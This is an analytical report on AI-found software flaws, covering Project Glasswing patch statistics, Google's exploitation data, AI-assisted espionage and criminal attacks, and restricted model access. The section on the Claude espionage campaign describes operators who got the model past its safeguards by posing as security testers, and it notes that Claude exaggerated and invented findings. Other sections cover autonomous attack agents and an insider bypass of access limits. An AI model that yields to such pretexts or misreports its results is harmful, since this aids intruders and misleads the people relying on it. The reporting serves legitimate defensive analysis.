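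Someone also has to sort the reports, and CNCERT/CC's database was already busy before AI systems became good at finding flaws. CNVD's weekly bulletin, *信息安全漏洞周报* (2025), reports that in one week of May 2025 the database catalogued 363 flaws, classed 273 of them as zero-days, and received 11,049 reports about the systems of government bodies and companies. If checking one flaw took an analyst a working day, 360's 3,432 would take one person almost 14 years. The ministry's academy anticipated some of this and in 2019 hired a company to build a system that checks and scores flaws automatically.

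A large number of reports is probably a bigger problem for China's defenders than for its intelligence services. Defenders have to deal with every serious flaw in the products Chinese people use, while an intelligence service can search the same reports for just the few products its targets use.

The two-day limit may also discourage companies from looking for flaws. A foreign maker that runs an AI system over its own code may find hundreds in a week and would have to report each one to the ministry long before it could fix them all. It could search more slowly, or delay classifying suspected flaws as confirmed. Either would leave its customers less safe, in China and elsewhere.

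### Compulsory reports and an agency's own finds

Under China's rule, the maker usually knows of a flaw first and the state learns of it from the maker, which is the reverse of the American VEP. The two governments therefore get different kinds of flaws. A reported flaw is normally on its way to being patched, so it may be useful for only weeks, while one that an agency finds itself can last for years, as the RAND data showed. Compulsory reporting is more useful to a service that wants many usable flaws quickly than to one trying to reach a single careful target over a long period.

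As written, the Chinese rule is better for the public in one respect, because it requires product makers to fix every flaw they learn of, while an American agency can get permission to leave one unpatched. But the rule doesn't limit what Chinese agencies do with flaws they find or buy themselves, and China has published no procedure for deciding which of those to keep secret.

Cary and Del Rosso advise the United States not to copy the system. The American government has neither the authority nor the means to defend private networks, so it could do little good with early reports, and a central store of unpatched flaws would attract foreign spies. China's store is also a target, since anyone who broke into it would get a current list of unpatched flaws in products used around the world, and the makers might never know that an intruder had read their reports.

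## Claude Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing and the patching of AI-found flaws

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and build exploits for them. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which lets organisations that maintain important software use the model to find and fix flaws in that software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By November the models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws, and the software's maintainers had patched 629.

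### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. It expected other developers to build equally capable models soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

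Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. The model succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level exercises in breaking into practice systems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so a well-guarded company might have stopped the attack. The tests also measured skill at breaking in, which overlaps only partly with finding unknown flaws, so they don't settle Schneier's objection.

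Any lead Anthropic had was short. The institute estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Access has widened since April. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts twelve major technology companies at the launch and about 150 more organisations in a later expansion, and the NSA reportedly has the model too. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access for vetted security teams. When Anthropic tried 50 attack tasks on a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 at the lowest level of access and none at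 the middle level, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Protection against misuse now depends heavily on how well Anthropic vets applicants.

### From a candidate to an installed fix

Glasswing's partners search their own code. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its main systems in the first weeks, 400 of them rated high or critical in severity. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, points out that partners can patch their own products without telling anyone, so outsiders can measure only Anthropic's search of open-source software.

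Suppose Mythos flags a possible flaw in a free library that televisions and phone apps use to display pictures. Anthropic adds it to a list of candidates. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the firm writes a report for the volunteers who maintain the library. They write a patch and release a new version. The television maker then has to include that version in its own update, and the television's owner has to install the update.

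Anthropic normally publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Until then it publishes only a hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from the description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the description appears, anyone can check that the two match, so Anthropic cannot quietly rewrite a finding.

Some maintainers prefer to get reports without waiting for a firm to check them. Since October they have been able to enrol in a fast track, which Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends for projects that already keep up with the serious flaws people report to them.

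Anthropic's public totals cover most of this route. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves some of the first figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked, mostly by outside firms | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Valid, as a share of those checked | 90.6% | 94.2% |
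| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed on users' devices | unknown | unknown |

By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings, all of which Mythos had rated serious. They agreed that 1,587 were real but rated only 1,094 as serious. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Among reported flaws of every severity, the share patched rose from 6 per cent in May to 12 per cent in November.

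### What the totals mean

The 94.2 per cent rate is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only the 17 per cent of candidates that the firms have checked. Anthropic gives them the serious ones first, so the rest may have a lower rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "valid" includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, so a finding can count as valid without improving security.

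VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, which sells data about flaws, counts only 217 fixes and says that looks like a "staggering failure". KIberblick traced the discrepancy to two Anthropic figures. The public list marks 217 findings as fixed, while the larger figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

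The same confusion affects VulnCheck's claim that only 15 more fixes had arrived since early September. An earlier analysis by the same VulnCheck researcher, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), reported Anthropic's total of patched flaws as 421. That total has since risen by 208, which is still slow for a list this long.

VulnCheck also cites more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws in the meantime, but on this list Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a flaw that its own models found twice. By September, somebody had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence of rediscovery.

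The criticism of severity ratings is stronger. Where both ratings were available, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws serious and the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent serious. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had reported as confirmed. One was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Later, curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 reports from the fast track, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess. Those 34 reports had skipped the outside firms, so they don't disprove the 94.2 per cent rate, but they show how much checking is left to maintainers when the firms aren't involved.

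Anthropic's largest total is the hardest to judge. In October the company said that Glasswing partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Schneier complained in June that the company was asking people to trust it without details, and there is still no public list of the flaws the partners counted. The total also does not show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

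### The 271 Firefox flaws

Fixes come much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Only a few of the 271 received their own CVE, the standard public catalogue number for a flaw. Mozilla has long grouped memory errors found by its own developers under shared numbers in its release notes, which probably accounts for most of the difference. The grouping is convenient for users because a single update fixes the whole group, but anyone who measured the work by counting CVEs would miss most of it.

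The Firefox figures matter for police hacking because Tor's browser, which the FBI attacked in the Playpen case, is built on Firefox. Patching the 271 flaws closed fewer than 271 ways in, because some would have been of little use to an attacker and others would have worked only as part of an exploit chain.

Anthropic's business customers, using a publicly available Claude model to search their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they did not have to go through volunteers. But volunteers can keep up if the reports are few and well checked. KIberblick's publisher runs its own AI search of open-source code and says that maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it verified and reported. The project is small and the figure is its own, but that fix rate is more than six times Glasswing's.

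### Why patching is now the bottleneck

The delay begins before maintainers receive a report. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its capacity to check findings by hand is still the limit. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through this review. The gap of about 4,100 includes duplicates and real flaws that Anthropic has not had the capacity to report.

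Anthropic therefore holds a list of confirmed flaws that the software's makers may not know about. Unlike an agency that keeps flaws for its own use, Anthropic intends to report them. But the list would still be useful to a thief, for the same reasons that make China's store of company reports a target.

The next constraint is maintainers' capacity to patch flaws. According to Anthropic's May report, they took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos, and several had asked the company to slow down. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and its count of patched flaws by about three. By 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. Clearing them at three a day would take almost four years, even if Anthropic stopped searching. These figures somewhat overstate the backlog, because some reports are false alarms and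 Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly.

AI can write patches too, but someone still has to check that a patch works and doesn't break anything else. The Hacker News cites research by the security companies 1Password and Veracode that found AI-written fixes can introduce new flaws. Maintainers are also getting reports from many people besides Anthropic. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can read them. That saves the developers from coordinating hundreds of secret repairs, and the risk is tolerable if they have judged the severity correctly.

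A finished patch may then wait for the next scheduled release, and large organisations usually test a release before installing it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release this year. A hospital that installs that release gets more protection from a single update but has more changes to test.

These delays are becoming more dangerous because it is harder to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer who found that AI agents could locate an unpatched flaw from a rough idea of what it involved. Open-source developers often discuss a repair across several projects before announcing it, and one careless remark may now reveal the flaw.

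The last delay, between a fix's release and its installation, can be permanent, because some televisions and routers never get another update from their makers. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release a fix, and warns that this doesn't mean people have installed it. Suppose maintainers patch half of the flaws reported to them, and 80 per cent of affected devices install each patch. The average device would still be vulnerable to 60 per cent of the flaws (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), and a device that never updates would be vulnerable to all of them.

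### Google's study of disclosure and exploitation

Glasswing's figures cover one company's searches. A study that Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 30 September provides the broadest public evidence on whether attackers are exploiting more flaws across all software.

The researchers examined flaws disclosed and exploited between January 2025 and August 2026. They separated zero-days from "n-days", which attackers exploit after the maker has disclosed and patched them. They rated each flaw's risk on Google's scale, which differs from the industry standard, and compared flaws that AI had probably found with all the others.

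Monthly disclosures of software flaws more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed during those eight months. That share will probably rise, because attackers had only a few weeks to use the flaws disclosed in August.

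| Exploited flaws | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 | 141 |
| Average per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Rated high risk | 28 | 75 |

The researchers, quoted in *Google* (Greig, 2026), attribute the growth to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Subtracting the zero-days leaves about two and a half n-days a month in 2025 and about seven in 2026, so n-days account for more than half of the increase. But *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) is too dismissive in calling the growth in zero-days marginal. Their monthly average rose by more than a third, and August, the most recent month in the data, had 22, though one month may be a fluke.

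Google's researchers explain the n-days tentatively, saying it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI to study patches and announcements than to discover new zero-days. They did not measure how many attackers used AI, so the timing is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

Half of the flaws that AI had probably found would let an attacker run code on a device remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Google rated 39 per cent of the probable AI finds low risk, compared with 69 per cent of the others, and 58 per cent medium risk, compared with 28 per cent. That leaves about 3 per cent of each group above medium.

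Google thinks this pattern arises largely because researchers tend to point the AI at critical systems. Human experts given the same targets might also have found more serious flaws, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is better than people at recognising which flaws matter.

An AI agent made by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its public disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. Google calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, which is fair because few cases have been confirmed.

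Google also counted more than 1,500 flaws in AI software disclosed in 2026, about half of them in tools for running AI agents, but could confirm attacks using only a handful. AI software flaws make up about 2 or 3 per cent of the year's disclosures, so new AI products explain little of the doubling. The researchers noted that many disclosures came from a few companies, including the router brand Totolink and the software maker Oracle, so the total is sensitive to what those companies do.

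The study cannot show how much of the doubling AI caused. Google undercounts the flaws AI finds because CVE records have no standard label for AI's involvement and cloud companies often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number. Like Google's earlier count of zero-days, the exploitation figures cover only detected attacks.

Other companies' totals differ widely. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, and Recorded Future (2026) counts 215, up 34 per cent on the year before. Rapid7, another security company, found 40 in the second quarter, about the same as a year earlier, although disclosures of serious flaws had doubled. The totals probably differ mostly because the companies count different things as exploitation and look in different places. VulnCheck, like Rapid7, found that disclosures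 were growing faster than exploitation.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI in the first half of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That rate, 1.3 per cent, was roughly the same as for flaws in general.

### Other developers' searches

Other people and other AI tools found most of those 1,061 flaws, since only 126 published CVEs had come from Glasswing by then. Google has used its Big Sleep system to look for flaws since 2024, and OpenAI introduced a comparable agent called Aardvark in October 2025. Tencent and 360 run similar efforts in China.

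Ranking these programmes by the totals they announce would be misleading. Most of Anthropic's candidates and 360's claimed finds are unconfirmed, while Mozilla's 271 flaws had been fixed before they were made public. Even CVE counts depend on whether a company gives each flaw its own number.

### What this says about the flaws agencies need

To read messages on a modern phone, an agency may need to chain several exploits together. It is hard to estimate from Glasswing's public totals how many flaws suitable for such a chain remain. The totals cover open-source projects, while much of an iPhone's software is closed-source. Phones contain some open-source code, but an attacker may be unable to reach a flaw there, or may need other flaws to make use of it. Apple could also have used AI to fix hundreds of flaws this year without any appearing in Anthropic's totals.

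Even a full count of the flaws found in phones would not tell us how many remain, but the overlap between two independent searches can help estimate that number. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later see how many of a second catch have marks. If one team finds *a* flaws, a second team independently finds *b*, and *c* flaws appear in both sets, the total is roughly *a* × *b* / *c*.

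Suppose two teams search the same phone software and find 200 and 150 flaws. If 30 of the flaws were found by both teams, the estimated total is 1,000, and about 680 are still undiscovered. If 120 were found by both, the estimated total is 250, and only about 20 are still undiscovered. Each team has found the same number in both cases, but an agency would have far more undiscovered flaws to find and use in the first.

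The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both teams use similar models, their findings will overlap more, and the estimate of how many flaws remain will be too low. A phone maker could still learn something by comparing the flaws found by very different models and by human experts. Makers have not published such comparisons for phones, and agencies have no reason to publish any they make.

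Attackers do not seem to be running out of usable flaws so far. Google saw 11 exploited zero-days a month in the first eight months of 2026, about as many in total as in all of 2025. But the supply could still be shrinking if attackers are using flaws sooner because they expect to lose them. Google's figures fit both explanations, and they don't separate phones from office equipment.

In April, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) predicted that AI would eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, after a period of heightened risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green has extended this idea to a point where states can no longer hack their targets.

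The transition will probably be uneven. Mozilla can fix hundreds of flaws in a release and send it to its users automatically, and the big phone makers have similar advantages. An agency that relies on flaws in browsers and new phones will probably lose them sooner. Old routers and small open-source projects are in a much worse position, because AI is finding their flaws faster than volunteers can fix them. For now, AI is giving state hackers more of the unrepaired weaknesses that Rob Joyce said they rely on in big networks.

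## Foreign and criminal use of AI tools to find and exploit flaws

Google and Anthropic have described specific attackers who use AI, though Google's trend study did not measure how many do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model for most of the work in a spying campaign. A year later Google described a system that turned newly released patches into attacks without a human operator. Both sides cite such cases in the dispute over whether developers should withhold their most capable models from the public.

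### A spying campaign run through Claude

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions but named no victims. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

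The human operators chose the targets, and Claude then looked for weaknesses, built exploits and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve a break-in or decide what to take. They got Claude to do this work by pretending to be from security firms testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work, based on the volume and pace of the requests, which reached several operations a second. That is good evidence that software was giving the commands, but the exact share depends on what is counted, which Anthropic does not specify. In the two examples it gives, Claude works for one to six hours and the operators spend two to 20 minutes reviewing the results, or roughly 4 per cent of the total time. Measured by time, Claude did even more than Anthropic estimates. But people made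 nearly all the most important decisions, such as whom to attack and whether to break into their systems.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont complained that the company had published no technical traces that other defenders could search for in their own networks. His complaint is fair, because without traces or named victims, outsiders cannot check the number of intrusions or the attribution to China. Dan Tentler asked why the model had worked so well for the attackers when it so often refuses other people's requests or fails at them. His doubt is less convincing, because Anthropic described many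 failures and only a few successes.

Beaumont also thought existing defences would probably catch the attacks, because the hackers relied on freely available software. Anthropic agrees that they relied on such software but finds this worrying, since combining ordinary tools takes less skill than inventing new ones. In a later comparison of misuse cases, Anthropic found that the group had used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers, but stood out because it had an AI agent coordinate those techniques.

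Anthropic does not claim that the group used a zero-day. The campaign is good evidence that AI can save a spy agency labour, but it offers little evidence about whether AI can find the secret flaws in popular products that agencies stockpile.

### A criminal group's zero-day

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a group of prominent criminal hackers who were planning to attack many organisations at once. They had a zero-day exploit for a popular open-source system administration tool, which let someone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication. Google did not name the tool or the hackers.

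Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals find the flaw and build the exploit. The exploit's code was full of textbook-style explanations and contained a severity score that a model appeared to have made up. Google did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. It added that language models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, in which a programmer has wrongly assumed that something can be trusted.

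"High confidence" is an analysts' judgement with no percentage attached, and the evidence that AI wrote the exploit is stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw. The style of the code is a strong sign that AI wrote it, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. The type of flaw makes discovery by AI plausible, though people find such mistakes too. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the evidence by calling this the first confirmed case.

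Google reported the flaw to the program's maker, which released a patch. Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, and SiliconANGLE reports that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them too. The Atlantic Council cited this case when it predicted cheaper spyware. However, the exploit needs a stolen password and may not have worked properly, so it is much less capable than the silent phone attacks that spyware vendors sell.

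State hackers were also experimenting with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, one North Korean group had used it to analyse known flaws and check exploits on a scale that would have been impractical by hand. A suspected Chinese group had used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform, though Google does not say whether the group got in. AI would give China's agencies more flaws, on top of those that companies already have to report to the state.

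### Attacks without a human operator

On 16 November 2026 Google published the November edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers attackers who let teams of AI agents carry out whole stages of real intrusions. Google's analysts believe one of these operations was the first that AI ran from end to end, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. In the sentence Otto quotes, however, Google says only that attackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without a human in the loop, which doesn't include choosing targets or using the stolen data.

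*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the evidence came from a single server that the attackers had left exposed. The server held data stolen from victims and a system that turned patches for popular web software into attacks. The stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Notes in the files were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state.

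One of those notes called the system a "pilot", so the operator may still have been testing it. The server also held ordinary hacking tools, which could account for some of the stolen data. The server's contents are therefore good evidence that such a system exists and that somebody used it, but poor evidence of how well it works.

The system attacked flaws that the software's makers had already patched, so it threatened people who had not yet updated. Google stresses that intruders still get in through stolen passwords and unpatched systems, much as Rob Joyce described in 2016, but faster and on a larger scale. An organisation that takes two weeks to test a patch now runs a greater risk than it did when attackers also needed two weeks to work out how to exploit the flaw.

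Criminals seeking money also used these multi-agent systems, as did suspected Chinese spies. According to Otto, the targets included an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. One China-linked group was building its own system, probably for espionage. For now the systems "trade stealth for velocity", in Google's words, and leave traces that make them easier to detect. Criminals who need only a few hours inside a network may accept that risk, but spies who want to read a ministry's mail for years probably won't. Google expects the systems to become stealthier.

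AI also produces many exploits that don't work. Developers patched two flaws in PHP, a common language for building websites, on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did nothing and were probably written by AI, but defenders had to spend time checking them.

The FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) provides the clearest public evidence of harm. ARTEX is a free system that its developer said was for authorised security tests. Attackers have used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and many other organisations. They took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In some attacks they gained high-level access to a network less than three hours after first targeting it.

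The alert's first version said that an attack through a cloud backup service had enabled access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Six days later, the alert text in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentioned only attempted sign-ins to those accounts.

### How much the companies can see

These reports show that spies and criminals use AI to break into networks, but they cannot show how common this is, because each company sees only part of the activity. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. Google draws on the use of Gemini, its own research and the break-ins its subsidiary Mandiant investigates. Nobody has a count of all intrusions, with or without AI, to compare these cases with.

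As with stolen exploits, the cases that become public tend to involve people who gave themselves away. The Chinese group, for example, used Claude so heavily and for so long that it triggered Anthropic's detection systems. A more careful intelligence service could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, where no AI company would see its requests. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers and users of American online services.

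Broad claims about how many attackers use AI call for the same caution. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is an assumption, and it covers criminals who use a model to polish fraudulent emails as well as those who use one to find zero-days.

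Mandiant, which sees break-ins from the victims' side, did not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. It found that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. This is compatible with Hultquist's view, since an attacker can use AI every day and still get in with a stolen password. Mandiant's finding also covers the year before most of the systems in Google's November report came into use.

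Researchers outside the AI companies had found more than 1,600 control panels for the free attack system exposed on the internet by early November, according to the FBI's alert. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count misses every panel behind a firewall, so it is only a rough measure of how far the system has spread.

Anthropic and Google also sell AI for defence, and Anthropic urges security teams to adopt it in its report on the Chinese campaign. This commercial interest is a reason to seek independent confirmation. The FBI's alert provides some, but it too cites private research, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026).

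### Unauthorised access to Mythos

In its 2025 report, Anthropic argued that it should keep releasing models that people could misuse in this way because the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defence. It said its own investigators had relied on Claude to analyse the campaign. Five months later, it limited Mythos to the organisations in Project Glasswing. The two decisions are consistent if Mythos was so much better at finding flaws that defenders needed to use it first.

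Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had got around the restriction on Mythos the day Anthropic announced the model. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. The group succeeded partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Two days after Bloomberg's story, Fortune (2026) relayed that the group still had access. Its members had reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating, and The Next Web reports that the company had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems.

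No harm is known to have followed. The group was using a service that Anthropic runs, so Anthropic could in principle cut off its access, which it could not do with a stolen copy of the model. But the episode resembles the Trenchant thefts, in which an insider also defeated the controls.

Each organisation Anthropic adds can repair more software but also raises the risk that access will leak, just as the risk of a leak grows when more agencies share an exploit. If each of the roughly 160 organisations had an independent 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 80 per cent (1 − 0.99^160).

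### Does holding a model back buy time?

The value of a restriction depends largely on how soon attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The *Open-weight models* page of the research group Epoch AI lists an estimate from 16 October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published earlier by Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups may have used different tests, so Epoch AI's higher estimate does not show that the gap has widened.

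If the estimate of six or seven months applies to Mythos, which was announced on 7 April, downloadable models of similar ability should be arriving about now, in October or early November. They may take longer, because Mythos was ahead of the trend for closed models.

The case for restricting new models is that defenders can use the months before open-weight models catch up. If a maker fixes a flaw and users install the patch before an open-weight model can find the flaw, attackers gain little from that model. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show that some makers can work that fast. Defenders also get this head start again with each new model, as long as developers restrict it and open-weight models still lag behind.

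Unlike restriction, open release also cannot be reversed. The developer of the attack system in the FBI's alert withdrew the system on 8 October after criminals had abused it, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating.

The argument against restriction is that it mostly hinders people who obey the rules. In June, Uren argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could confine such abilities to well-meaning users. A small security firm that Anthropic has not vetted may have to check its code with a weaker model, while a hostile state can build its own model or get access to Mythos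 through a contractor.

Attackers have alternatives to American models. The FBI found that those using the free attack system mostly chose Chinese models, because they were capable, cheap and had no noticeable safeguards when users described the work as security testing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Opponents of restriction can argue that the safeguards on American models did not stop these attackers, while supporters can reply that the safeguards pushed them towards weaker models. Price also influenced the attackers' choice, so the FBI's finding does not show how much the safeguards mattered.

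The backlog of open-source repairs complicates the case both for restricting Mythos and for opening it to everyone. Almost seven months after the model's launch, most of the reported flaws still had no known patch, so a head start of that length was much too short for the maintainers. But open access would have sent them even more reports, when they needed help with repairs more than another way to find flaws.

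Withholding the newest model also does not stop attacks that an older one can already carry out. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had built working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the victim had to click only once. Because Firefox is open source, anyone can read a fix before the update arrives. A state hacker could use that interval to attack even a target who installs every update promptly. Mozilla could shorten that interval by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, and no restriction on Mythos would have the same effect.

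A delay of about six months is therefore most useful to makers that can fix their products and update nearly every device within that time.

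## Matthew Green's forecast that software will become too secure for state hacking

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expects AI to remove so many flaws that states will struggle to hack anyone who uses mainstream software. In *Everything is about to “go dark”*, Green (2026) predicted on 14 August 2026 that within two years the most important programs would probably "run out of remotely-exploitable bugs", which attackers can use over a network without physical access to the device. Green thinks this is great for security but a "nightmare" for police and intelligence agencies, and he fears what governments will demand once they can no longer hack into devices.

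### From better bug-finding to new backdoors

Green predicts that AI will find flaws faster than programmers introduce them, and that software makers will fix what it finds. Major software would then have few remotely exploitable flaws left, so police and spies would lose the access that depended on them. He expects governments to turn to mandated access instead, ordering companies to keep protected data readable.

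The last step draws on the San Bernardino case, in which the FBI dropped its fight with Apple once a vendor could open the phone. Since then, agencies have often been able to hack a device instead of fighting its maker. TechCrunch's *How AI could make it harder for governments to use hacking tools*, published on 31 August, reports the same worry, that a shortage of flaws could revive calls for backdoors. This could happen even if encryption got no stronger. Ofonagoro (2026) points out in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that the trade in hacking tools works only while there are bugs left to find.

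Green expects such backdoors to weaken American systems and give foreign adversaries new ways in, just as the country is learning to defend its networks. He says he has no idea what to do about it.

A mandated backdoor could survive even if AI finds every flaw in software, because it doesn't have to be hidden. The company builds it on purpose, usually with a key, and has to leave it there even after it is discovered. An attacker would try to steal the key or trick an official who is allowed to use it.

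Governments were asking for mandated access long before AI threatened their hacking, so new demands would not show that Green is right about software flaws. The earlier steps in his forecast need separate evidence.

### How fast could the stock of flaws shrink?

Suppose that each year programmers add *n* flaws to a piece of software and its maker removes a share *r* of the existing ones. The number of flaws, *S*, stops changing when the number removed equals the number added, or *r* × *S* = *n*, so it settles at *n*/*r*.

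The table starts with 1,000 flaws. All its figures are invented.

| New flaws a year (*n*) | Share removed a year (*r*) | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 300 | 50% | 800 | 700 | 600 |
| 100 | 90% | 200 | 120 | 111 |
| 20 | 50% | 520 | 280 | 40 |

If AI helps the maker remove 50 per cent of the stock of flaws each year instead of 10 per cent, the stock eventually falls from 1,000 to 200. After two years, the period Green gives, 400 flaws are still left. If new code also triples the number of flaws added each year, the stock settles at 600, so the reduction is half as large.

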